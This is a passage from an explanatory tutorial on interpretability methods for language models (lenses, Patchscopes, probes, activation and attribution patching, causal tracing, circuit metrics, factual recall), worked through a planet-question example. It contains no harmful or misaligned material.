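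The matrix $V^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $V$, recovers the two amounts even if the directions overlap, and $\sigma$ swaps those amounts. If the vector had 5 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" (invented numbers), the swap would leave it with 0.5 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The rest of the vector stays the same. When the researchers made this swap at every position, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

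They repeated the test on 50 two-step factual prompts, replacing the intermediate concept with a random one of the same kind. A trial succeeded if the answer implied by the replacement became the model's top choice. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models they tested, had a success rate of 54%, while Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 both had 70%. In a third test, they made the same swap across many different questions, for example "France" for "China" in questions about the capital, the language and the continent. This succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps failed more often when the original concept was already faint in the lens, and especially often with number words.

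The swap could also work because the direction for "spider" overlaps with the direction for "8", so that replacing the concept partly replaces the answer. To check this, the researchers swapped the answers themselves at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model first represents the spider and then computes the number of legs from that.

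Nanda finds this persuasive for Claude, but his replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, had mixed results. The case for hidden intermediate steps is therefore strongest for models that outsiders cannot examine. In the replication, the tests on multilingual prompts and misspelled words worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because Qwen is less capable or because of mistakes in the replication. On two-step facts, swapping the answer had a stronger effect than swapping the intermediate concept, so the overlap explanation remained possible. He suspects the facts were too easy and included pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related.

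### What the Jacobian lens misses

The lens can only output single tokens, so a reader has to guess multi-token concepts such as "nearest planet" or "Proxima Centauri" from fragments. A token can also have several meanings. The lens has the same direction for "Mercury" the planet, the metal and the Roman god.

The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate. If it listed "Mercury", "Neptune" and "Sun" at the last position, one couldn't tell which planet the model had matched with "nearest" and which appeared only because the prompt concerned planets. At some positions, the top words make no sense. In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the output is mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these layers contain nothing that could be put into words or whether the lens can't read them.

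A further experiment suggests that many tasks don't depend on what the lens shows. At each position, over a range of layers, the researchers removed the ten most strongly active lens directions from the vector. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, to disrupt its reasoning but not its ability to answer. On Sonnet 4.5, the strongest version of this intervention reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. It barely affected multiple-choice exams, judgements of sentiment and grammar, or questions whose answer was in an accompanying text. Performance on translation, summarising and open trivia questions fell well below that of an unmodified Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematical word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly.

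It isn't clear whether answering the planet question involves these representations. The paper counts one-step factual recall among the automatic tasks, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) likewise lists "recalling simple facts" among those that don't involve them. But the trivia questions also test recall, and the model did badly on them. One possible reason is that a multiple-choice exam includes the right answer among the options, so the model only has to recognise it. Another is that trivia questions often describe a thing indirectly, which makes them two-step questions. "The planet nearest to the Sun" is simple enough to be stored as a familiar phrase, in which case the lens might show no intermediate step. The experiment also provides little evidence about the answer itself, because "Mercury" would probably be among the ten most likely words and so would be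 left intact.

### Letting the model describe the vector

Patchscopes, a method that Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the model itself to translate its activations into words. The researcher saves a vector from the original run and starts a second run on a different prompt designed to draw out a description, such as "Paris: the capital of France. Beethoven: a German composer. X:". Without changing the original run, the researcher then replaces the activation at the position of "X" with the saved vector and lets the model continue.

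If the saved vector came from "is" in the planet prompt, the continuation might be "the planet closest to the Sun". A phrase like this can express relations that a list of single words can't. The model's later layers decode the vector, so the translation doesn't have to be a single matrix.

The same flexibility makes the result harder to trust. A vector that represented only "Mercury" could lead to the same description, because the model can fill in the rest from its weights. Gurnee and colleagues warn that methods producing free text need considerably more compute than their lens and are more likely to produce descriptions with no basis in the activations. A sensible check would be to insert the matching vector from the "farthest" prompt instead. If the description stayed the same, it would have to come from something that prompt shares with the original, or from the second prompt, which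 receives the vector.

### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to find something the researcher has chosen in advance, whereas the vocabulary or the model determines the output of lenses and Patchscopes. For example, a probe can be trained to identify an athlete's sport. CounterFact is convenient for this because it includes many athletes, each with a sport.

1. Collect sentences that mention the athletes, and label each sentence with the athlete's sport.
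2. Run the model on every sentence and save the vector at one position after one layer, such as the last token of the name after layer 15.
3. For each sport $s$, fit a list of weights $\mathbf{w}_s$ and a constant $b_s$, leaving the language model's own weights alone. The probe's probability for the sport is
$$P(s \mid \mathbf{r}) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{w}_s\cdot\mathbf{r} + b_s}}{\sum_{s'} e^{\mathbf{w}_{s'}\cdot\mathbf{r} + b_{s'}}}.$$
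4. Measure the accuracy on sentences that the probe did not see in training.
5. Repeat this for other layers and positions to see where the accuracy rises.

Some studies use the output of a single attention head instead of the whole stream, for instance to look for the relation in a question.

This procedure can't work on the planets because there are only eight of them. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 weights per label, so unless the eight planets' vectors are linearly dependent, it can score 100% on any of the 256 ways to split them into two groups, including arbitrary ones. There is also no good way to test the probe. If the researcher kept Mercury for the test, the probe would never have seen the label it was supposed to produce. Adding paraphrases would only repeat the same eight facts. A probe can therefore show that a layer contains information about a class of facts, such as the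 sports of athletes, but researchers can't train one on a single answer.

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama 2's activations for tens of thousands of names. The probes could estimate the location of a place or the date of a historical figure from the activations at its name, even for names left out of the probes' training data.

Even with many examples, high accuracy can come from the probe and not from the model. A probe that can tell LeBron James from other athletes could simply memorise that he goes with "basketball". In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to measure this, called a control task. Each athlete receives a random sport, which stays the same in every sentence about that person. The model can't know these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. The same athletes have to appear in the training and test sentences,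 as otherwise nobody could predict the random labels at all. The probe's selectivity is the difference

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}.$$

Here is the calculation for two probes and four sports, with invented numbers. Guessing would give 25%.

| Probe | Real sports | Random sports | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90% | 55% | 35 points |
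| Small neural network | 93% | 88% | 5 points |

The neural network probe is slightly more accurate than the linear probe, but it does nearly as well when the labels are meaningless. Its 93% is therefore poor evidence that the activations encode the sport in any orderly way, and the linear probe's 90% is better evidence. Using grammatical labels, Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes of the time were not selective.

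Selectivity doesn't measure whether the model uses what the probe finds. Bau Lab notes in its teaching material that probes need labels chosen in advance and that the results may not reflect how the model does its original task.

### Information the model doesn't use

Gurnee and colleagues showed that a word can be readable from a model's activations in several tasks but affect its output in only some of them. They gave the model short passages in Spanish and other languages and asked it to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the text, or notice a sentence in a different language. All of these tasks depended on the language of the passage, and the word for that language appeared in the lens about equally often in each. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations, the model called the passage French and named Victor Hugo instead of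 Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the text in fluent Spanish and noticed the French sentence.

In its summary of the work, Anthropic compares a representation that the model doesn't use to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Someone who only reads a representation can't tell whether the model uses it.

The same gap can exist within a single probe. For 90 two-step prompts, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for the unspoken intermediate concept, such as China. To get a direction that stands for China, they averaged the activations over prompts that implied China in different ways, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split this direction into a part made up of 25 lens directions, which typically accounted for 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the lens part for that of another concept of the same kind, such as another country,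 changed the answer accordingly in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% once they stopped it from altering the lens directions further on. Most of what the probe had picked up was information about the concept that played little part in producing the answer.

Models also retrieve facts before it is clear which ones are relevant. Nanda notes that in the earlier Michael Jordan example, the model retrieves basketball, Chicago and much else at "Jordan", because the rest of the sentence is not yet available at that point. A lens or a probe could find "Chicago" there, although it contributes nothing to the answer. Similarly, "Mercury" might be readable at "Sun" because the two often occur together. The contrast prompt offers a partial check that needs no intervention. If "Mercury" is just as strong at "Sun" when "farthest" replaces "nearest" in the prompt, its presence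 there does not depend on "nearest".

Suppose "Mercury" first became the logit lens's top-ranked token at "is" in the planet prompt after layer 22 (an invented number). Layer 22 may not have retrieved the fact. An attention head in that layer could have copied "Mercury" from "Sun", where an earlier MLP had produced it. "Mercury" could also have been present at "is" since layer 16 along a direction that the lens can't read, so that layer 22 only converted it. Or its score may have risen steadily for ten layers and overtaken that of "the" at layer 22, in which case no single layer is responsible. The reading would be the same in all of these cases, so to tell them apart, a researcher has to change activations at particular layers and positions and see whether the answer changes.

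## Changing activations to find which ones matter

Activation patching tests an activation by replacing it with its value from another run while the rest of the model computes as usual. In the layer 22 example, a researcher could overwrite the output of each attention head in that layer in turn to see whether any head had brought "Mercury" to the last position.

Zhang and Nanda describe the method as three runs. For the planet prompts, they would be:

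1. Run the model on "The planet nearest to the Sun is" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The planet farthest from the Sun is" and record the logit difference between "Mercury" and "Neptune".
3. Run the "farthest" prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved value from the "nearest" run. The later layers recompute everything that depends on it. Record the new logit difference.

Repeating the last run for other activations gives each one a score, which is the share of the gap between the two prompts' outputs that it closes. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, then moving to smaller ones.

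Some results are certain in advance, which makes them good checks on the code. Patching any activation at "planet" must change nothing, because the two prompts are identical up to and including that word. Patching the vector at "is" after the last layer must restore the full logit difference, because the model computes its scores from that vector alone.

### Restoring and removing

The steps above restore part of the "nearest" run inside the "farthest" run. One can also insert activations from the "farthest" run into the "nearest" run to see which ones remove the preference for "Mercury". Heimersheim and Nanda call the first direction denoising and the second noising, and they stress that the two are not symmetric.

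Suppose, as before, that the logit difference is 6 for "nearest" and −5 for "farthest", a gap of 11 points. In this invented model, five attention heads account for the whole gap. Head A adds 2.2 points by itself. Heads B1 and B2 together add 4.4 points, but only if both carry the "nearest" signal. Heads C1 and C2 add the remaining 4.4 points if at least one of them carries that signal.

| Activation replaced | Restoring (starts at −5) | Removing (starts at 6) |
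|---|---|---|
| Anything at "planet" | −5 (0%) | 6 (0%) |
| Head A | −2.8 (20%) | 3.8 (20%) |
| Head B1 or B2 | −5 (0%) | 1.6 (40%) |
| Head C1 or C2 | −0.6 (40%) | 6 (0%) |
| Final vector at "is" | 6 (100%) | −5 (100%) |

Restoring B1 does nothing because B2 still carries the "farthest" signal. Removing C1 does nothing because C2 still carries the "nearest" signal. A researcher who only restored activations would miss both B heads, and one who only removed them would miss both C heads.

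Restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient to bring back the answer, and removing it tests whether it is necessary to keep the answer. In real models, one head can depend on another's output, and backup components can take over from damaged ones. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore proposes combining the two tests.

Restoring a single node can bring back the answer even if other nodes also helped produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there activates on the pair and raises the score of "Prize". If the contrast prompts are random words, restoring the neuron brings back "Prize" even though the head's output is still wrong, because the neuron's saved activation already includes the head's effect from the original run. Restoring only the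 head doesn't bring back "Prize", since the neuron also needs "Peace". Removing each component in turn shows that the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words are all necessary.

Patching a node also changes everything downstream of it, so the result doesn't show which route the effect took. If head A matters, it may raise the score of "Mercury" directly or through a later neuron. Path patching separates these cases by letting the replaced value reach only one chosen target, while every other component still receives the old value.

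Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, used both directions on five open-weight models. The models had to copy a domain name or an IP address from a record in the prompt. The contrast prompt contained the same record but asked for its category. For each head $h$, they calculated

$$N(h) = \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, with } h \text{ from contrast}),$$

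$$S(h) = \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{contrast, with } h \text{ from question}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{contrast}).$$

$N$ measures necessity and $S$ measures sufficiency. The researchers ranked heads by the sum, so a head could score well even if one of the two was zero. They also required that zeroing a head hurt this task more than it hurt three control tasks on average. After a further check, one to nine heads remained in each model, out of 128 to 1,152. We should expect a much longer list for the planets, because here the answer was already in the prompt and the heads only had to find and copy it.

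### What to put in an activation's place

Researchers take replacement values from a contrast prompt or use ablation, which replaces an activation with zero or with its average over many texts. Whether a node looks important can depend on which replacement value they use.

Suppose a neuron is always active, with an activation of 5.2 on the "nearest" prompt, 4.9 on the "farthest" prompt and 5.0 on average. Each unit of activation adds one point to the logit difference. On the "nearest" prompt, setting the neuron to zero lowers the logit difference by 5.2 points, so it would look like one of the most important neurons in the model. Setting it to its average lowers the difference by only 0.2 points, and using its value from the "farthest" prompt lowers it by 0.3. The neuron contributes very little to choosing Mercury over Neptune, but zeroing it has a large effect because it is normally active.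 The 12 always-active neurons that Arora and colleagues removed by hand could look vital under zero ablation for the same reason.

| Replacement | What it tests | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | whether the model needs the node's output at all | zero may be far from any value the node normally takes |
| Average over many texts | whether the model needs what is particular to this prompt | the average may be a value that never occurs |
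| Noise on a key word, followed by restoring | whether the node carries information about that word | later layers receive inputs unlike any real text |
| Value from a contrast prompt | whether the model needs what differs between the prompts | the run mixes two sentences, and what they share stays hidden |

An average can be unnatural even though it comes from real data. If a neuron's activation is 0 on half of all texts and 10 on the other half, its average is 5, which later layers have never received. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument by Chan and colleagues that replacing activations with either zeros or averages moves a model too far from activations that can occur. Heimersheim and Nanda still consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for most activations.

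Zhang and Nanda give evidence that adding noise is worse than swapping the names, because noise can disrupt the mechanism under study. On the ordinary John and Mary sentences, the three name-copying heads in GPT-2 small gave the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention. When the researchers swapped the names, the heads behaved the same way with the names' roles reversed. When they added noise instead, the heads gave the two names 0.26 and 0.21 of their attention.

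This affected the results when Zhang and Nanda patched some earlier heads that steer the copying heads. With exchanged names, restoring the earlier heads' output recovered the whole logit difference (1.04, where 1 is full recovery). With noise, it recovered only 0.49, probably because the copying heads were still receiving other damaged inputs. Noise even made one helpful early head appear to hurt the model's performance.

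Patching from a contrast prompt avoids much of this because every inserted value comes from a real sentence. The combination may still be unnatural, since part of the model then processes "nearest" and another part "farthest". Zhang and Nanda would use noise only when no suitable replacement word has the same number of tokens.

### Causal tracing

Patching became well known as a way to study facts through causal tracing, a method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. They applied it to 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly. For each fact, they added noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "The Space Needle", using ten different samples of noise. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, and it lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%.

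They then restored one residual stream vector at a time and found large effects at the last position in the late layers, as expected, and also at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring the subject token's vector at layer 15, out of 48, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

To find out which components mattered, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with only 1.6 for attention. Attention was more important at the last position, where restoring it in ten layers around layer 32 raised the probability to 16.5%.

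Meng and colleagues also restored a vector at the subject while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their noisy values. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers largely kept theirs. The MLPs' contribution at the subject therefore seems to be complete by the higher layers. They proposed that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about a subject as the model processes its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They found similar patterns in models with 6 and 20 billion weights, but not for every fact. In a prompt about who developed Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last subject token, "Player".

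How sharply the effect concentrates depends on the method. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with different choices and found three reasons for caution, besides the higher peak that noise produces:

- Restoring several layers together exaggerates the peak. With windows of three, five and ten layers, it was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the effects from restoring the same layers one by one.
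- Probability makes the last subject token stand out more than the logit difference does. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with another, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times that at the middle subject tokens if they measured probability, but only 1.22 times if they measured the logit difference.
- With noise and the logit difference, the ratio was 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect.

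The last subject token clearly matters, but these results don't show that the model stores the fact in a single layer at that token. Later studies found that the layers with the strongest effects are often not the best to edit. Hochman and colleagues attribute this to the model needing several layers to compute a fact.

### The cost of testing every node

Each exact patch needs its own forward pass. Llama 3.1 8B has about 4.1 million neurons over the nine positions of the planet prompt. The three positions up to "planet" need no test, which leaves about 2.75 million. At an assumed speed of 50 passes a second, testing them all would take about 15 hours for a single pair of prompts, which is slow but possible. However, if neurons are redundant, as the C heads above are, removing them has a visible effect only when they are removed together, and there are about 3.8 trillion pairs to try.

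Testing every node, even one at a time, quickly becomes impractical with longer prompts and larger models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, has 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Averaging over many prompts multiplies the number of tests. Researchers therefore usually estimate the effects of all the nodes first and run exact tests only on the most promising ones.

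### Attribution patching

The usual estimate relies on the gradient, which is the rate at which the logit difference changes when an activation changes slightly. A backward pass, the same calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, gives the gradient for every activation in the model at once. Attribution patching multiplies it by the difference between the node's values on the two prompts:

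$$\text{AtP}(a) = (a_{\text{near}} - a_{\text{far}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial\,\text{LD}}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{near}}.$$

With this choice of sign, a positive score means that the node's value in the "nearest" run pushes the output towards "Mercury" more than its "farthest" value would. If a neuron's activation were 3 for "nearest" and 1 for "farthest", and the gradient were 0.8, the score would be (3 − 1) × 0.8 = 1.6. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score all 2.75 million neurons.

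The estimate assumes that the rest of the model responds linearly, so it goes wrong when the response saturates, or levels off. Suppose a neuron adds $4\min(a, 1)$ points to the logit difference, so that its effect grows until the activation $a$ reaches 1 and then stays at 4. Let $a$ be 3 for "nearest" and 0 for "farthest". Changing the activation from 3 to 0 lowers the logit difference by 4 points, so the neuron is an important cause. But the gradient at $a = 3$ is zero, so attribution patching gives the neuron a score of (3 − 0) × 0 = 0.

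Taking the gradient from the "farthest" run instead leads to the opposite error. The slope at $a = 0$ is 4, so the score is 3 × 4 = 12, three times the true effect.

Kramár and colleagues found that saturation often hides important nodes in attention, where the softmax function flattens out once a head gives nearly all its weight to one position. They fixed this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model, which adds less compute than two forward passes.

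Kramár and colleagues also found that a node's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel. Suppose a node raises the logit difference by 5 points directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, it becomes 4.95, and the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true value. To catch such nodes, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect removes the cancellation, so the node gets a high score in that pass.

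Researchers then test nodes exactly, starting with those that have the highest estimates. This rules out nodes whose estimates were too high, but they may never test a node whose estimate is near zero. They can patch random groups of the remaining nodes to estimate how likely they are to have missed an important one.

### Integrated gradients

A single gradient can mislead because it describes only one point. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path between the two values of the activation. Arora and colleagues use a version for internal activations. In the notation used here, it is

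$$\text{IG}(a) = (a_{\text{near}} - a_{\text{far}})\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial\,\text{LD}}{\partial a}\right|_{a_{\text{far}} + \alpha(a_{\text{near}} - a_{\text{far}})} d\alpha .$$

In practice, researchers replace the integral with an average over a few evenly spaced points. For the saturated neuron, ten such points are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and so on up to 3. The slope is 4 at the three points below 1 and zero at the other seven, so the average is 1.2.

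| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 4 − 0 | 4 |
| Attribution patching from the "nearest" run | 3 × 0 | 0 |
| Attribution patching from the "farthest" run | 3 × 4 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients, ten points | 3 × 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Integrated gradients, exact integral | 3 × 4/3 | 4 |

If only one node changes along the path, the exact integral matches activation patching, because adding up the slopes of a curve gives its total rise. But patching is the better choice for a single node, since one patched run measures directly what ten gradients approximate. The method saves time only if many nodes change together and share the same backward passes. Each gradient then also depends on the changes in the other nodes, so the scores no longer equal the effects of patching the nodes one at a time.

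### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching with exact patching on factual prompts in five models. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 42% and 69% of the range of true effects, and 53% for Llama 3.1 8B. On the John and Mary task, the error for Llama was only 20%.

They trace most of the error to the way later layers respond to the change, and propose a correction that includes the curvature of this response:

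$$\text{effect} \approx \mathbf{g}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top} H\,\boldsymbol{\delta}.$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the change in the activation, $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes. Applying the correction in five small steps reduced the error on the John and Mary task from 20% to under 4%, but on the factual prompts it reduced the error only from 53% to 49%. This kind of correction can fail. For the saturated neuron, a single step adds nothing because the second derivative is also zero on the flat part of the curve.

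Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for even the one-step correction, but one forward pass for patching the head exactly. Exact patching is therefore the better choice for a short list of doubtful nodes.

The errors on factual prompts may be unusually large because the researchers corrupted those prompts by replacing one token with a random one. Swapping closely related words, such as "nearest" and "farthest", might give smaller errors. The estimates can also rank nodes fairly well even when they get the sizes of the effects wrong. On factual prompts in Gemma 2 2B, where the error was 52%, the rankings from estimated and exact effects had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 means the same order. Attribution patching is therefore more useful for deciding which nodes to test than for measuring how much a node contributed.

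A few exact tests can also improve the estimates for untested nodes. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the estimates for many components are off in the same direction on a given prompt. They patched a small sample exactly, took the median error and added it to the remaining estimates. With 256 exact tests per layer, this lowered the average error for neurons in Gemma 2 9B by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to test the highest-scoring neurons.

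The gains were larger across many prompts for the same task, because a component's error tends to recur from one prompt to the next. Corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in attention heads' average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%. This doesn't help much with the planets, which have only a few prompts to learn from. Another approach, RelP, changes how the gradient passes through the model's nonlinear steps and needs only one backward pass.

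### Faithfulness and completeness

Even perfect scores for individual nodes wouldn't show whether a set of them can produce the answer together. To test such a set, called a circuit, researchers replace the activations outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Then they replace the activations inside it and measure how much of the behaviour the rest of the model can still produce.

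Arora and colleagues use the average logit difference over a set of prompts, here written $m$. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, $\overline{C}$ everything outside it, and $\varnothing$ the model with all of its nodes ablated. In each case, the nodes named stay active and the others take their average values:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

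Suppose the full model scores 6 and the fully ablated model scores 0. If the circuit alone scores 4.8, its faithfulness is 4.8/6 = 0.8. If the model scores 1.5 without the circuit, the completeness is 1.5/6 = 0.25. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. Here the circuit reproduces 80% of the preference for "Mercury", but the rest of the model can still produce 25%. The two figures needn't add up to 1, because nodes can depend on one another or duplicate one another's effects.

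The five attention heads from earlier show why we need both measures. Here we replace the ablated heads' values with their values from the "farthest" run instead of with their averages, so the fully ablated model scores −5.

| Circuit | Circuit alone | Faithfulness | Circuit removed | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five heads | 6 | 1 | −5 | 0 |
| All except C2 | 6 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| All except B2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | −5 | 0 |

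Leaving out C2 raises completeness to 0.4 but doesn't affect faithfulness, because C1 does the same job. Leaving out B2 lowers faithfulness to 0.6 but doesn't affect completeness, because B2 has no effect without B1. If a study reported only one of these scores, an incomplete circuit could appear perfect.

A circuit can also have high faithfulness while missing helpful nodes, if it leaves out nodes that work against the right answer. Suppose helpful nodes add 8 points and harmful ones subtract 2, for a total of 6. A circuit with three quarters of the helpful contributions and none of the harmful ones would also score 6, for a faithfulness of 1. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. Measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead is a partial remedy, because it counts any departure from the full model's predictions as an error, but it also responds to changes unrelated to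 the planets.

Both measures depend on the texts used for the averages. If the averages came only from the "nearest" and "farthest" prompts, the ablated nodes would keep everything the two prompts have in common, including the information that a planet's name comes next. The circuit would need only the nodes that determine whether the answer is Mercury or Neptune. With averages over ordinary text, the circuit would also need the nodes that establish that the answer is a planet, so the same list of nodes could have much lower faithfulness.

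A circuit's size also matters, because a circuit that included the whole model would be perfectly faithful. Heimersheim and Nanda consider recovering 80% of the performance with 1% of the components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. Arora and colleagues therefore measure circuits of many sizes and look for the smallest with high faithfulness and low completeness. They choose the nodes using 300 pairs of sentences and test the circuit on 40 others. For the planets, the test set would have to be mainly paraphrases, so a good score would show that the circuit works for other wordings of the same question, but not for other facts.

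## How the parts of a fact are brought together

Patching and attribution produce a long list of nodes with scores. Knowing how language models usually assemble a fact makes the list easier to interpret, because it suggests which positions and layers to expect. In the best-supported account, early MLPs first add information about the subject at its last token. Information about the relation then moves to the end of the prompt, where attention heads finally extract the right attribute from the subject. Most of the evidence comes from older models and from facts about people, places and companies, so a trace of the planet prompt may not match this account.

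### Blocking attention between words

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out these stages on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and GPT-J, which has 28 layers and six billion weights. They used CounterFact prompts that the models completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. (The GPT-2 XL prompts are probably the same 1,209 that Saynova and colleagues later examined, so the results may average over recall and guesswork.)

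Their main tool was attention knockout, which stops one position from reading another. Before a head computes its attention weights, it has a raw score $s_{jk}$ for each position $k$ that position $j$ could read. The softmax turns these scores into weights:

$$A_{jk} = \frac{e^{s_{jk}}}{\sum_{k' \le j} e^{s_{jk'}}}.$$

Setting a score to minus infinity makes the weight exactly zero, and the remaining positions share all the attention. For example, if a head at "is" gave 0.6 of its attention to "Sun", 0.3 to "nearest" and 0.1 to "is" (invented numbers), blocking "Sun" would leave 0.75 for "nearest" and 0.25 for "is". Causal tracing shows which positions hold useful information, and attention knockout adds the layers at which that information moves.

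To reduce the chance that information had already moved before the blocked layer, Geva and colleagues blocked every head in nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL, or five of GPT-J, and repeated the test with other groups of layers throughout the model. Blocking the last position from reading the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, with the largest falls in the middle and upper layers. Blocking it from reading the other words, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers. The subject's last token mattered most, and the prediction usually stayed the same when the last position could read no other part of the subject.

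The sizes of these effects partly reflect how heavily such models depend on the first position, whatever word is there. When the researchers left that position open, blocking the subject caused a drop of up to 40% instead of 60%. The effect of blocking the relation also depended on how many layers the researchers blocked at once. In GPT-2 XL, blocking the relation words in a single layer made no significant difference. This suggests that the model takes in the relation over several layers, so testing one layer at a time could miss its effect.

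### What the model adds to the subject

Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the subject's last token to see what information was available there to the prompt's last position. For the American football player Joe Montana, the top words at layer 22 of GPT-J included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired".

They also measured this across the whole dataset. For each subject, they collected words from Wikipedia paragraphs that mentioned it, removed the common ones, and calculated what share of the lens's top 50 words were on the list. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2 XL, it was 4.1%, so the layers appear to add most of the information. The logit lens is unreliable in early layers and could understate the information in the embeddings, but the share kept rising in the last few layers, where the lens works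 better.

The researchers then set the outputs of either the MLPs or the attention heads to zero at the subject's last token, ten layers at a time. Removing early MLPs reduced the share of related words at layer 40 by about 88% on average, while removing attention reduced it by less than 30%.

### MLPs as key-value memories

A common explanation of how MLPs can supply facts treats each neuron as an entry in a memory. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, call a neuron's input weights its key and its output weights its value. For an MLP with ReLU neurons, and leaving out constants, the output is

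$$\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{k}_i \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i .$$

The key $\mathbf{k}_i$ determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the value $\mathbf{v}_i$ is what the neuron then adds to the stream.

Suppose the stream at "Sun" had only two numbers, one for astronomy and one for newspapers, and the MLP had only two neurons. Neuron 1 has the key (1, 0), and its value raises every planet's score by 1. Neuron 2 has the key (0, 1), and its value raises the score of "tabloid" by 1.5. In a text about astronomy, the stream might be (2, −1). Neuron 1 then has an activation of 2 and neuron 2 has an activation of 0, so the MLP raises every planet's score by 2. In a text about the British newspaper, the stream might be (−1, 2), and the MLP would raise the score of "tabloid" by 3 without changing the planets' scores. The MLP retrieves different information for the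 same word because earlier attention heads have changed the stream.

In Llama, the key consists of two lists of weights, $\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}$ and $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}$, and a negative activation subtracts the value. The description otherwise holds, and researchers still use it, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

The 2020 study tested the idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. Its researchers sampled 160 neurons and found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students identified at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers, the texts often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

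The values were harder to interpret. Even in the upper layers, for at most about 3.5% of neurons was the word that the value favoured most also the next word in the neuron's strongest example, though this is far above chance. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's combined output favoured a word that no single neuron favoured most. An MLP can therefore supply "Mercury" even if none of its neurons favours "Mercury" most.

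### Extracting the answer

The enriched subject contains many attributes, and the model has to pick one. To find out where this happens, Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to the combined output of each layer's attention heads at the last position. The top word in at least one layer matched the model's final answer in 68.2% of prompts for GPT-2 XL and 76.7% for GPT-J. For the MLPs at the last position, the figures were only 31.3% and 41%.

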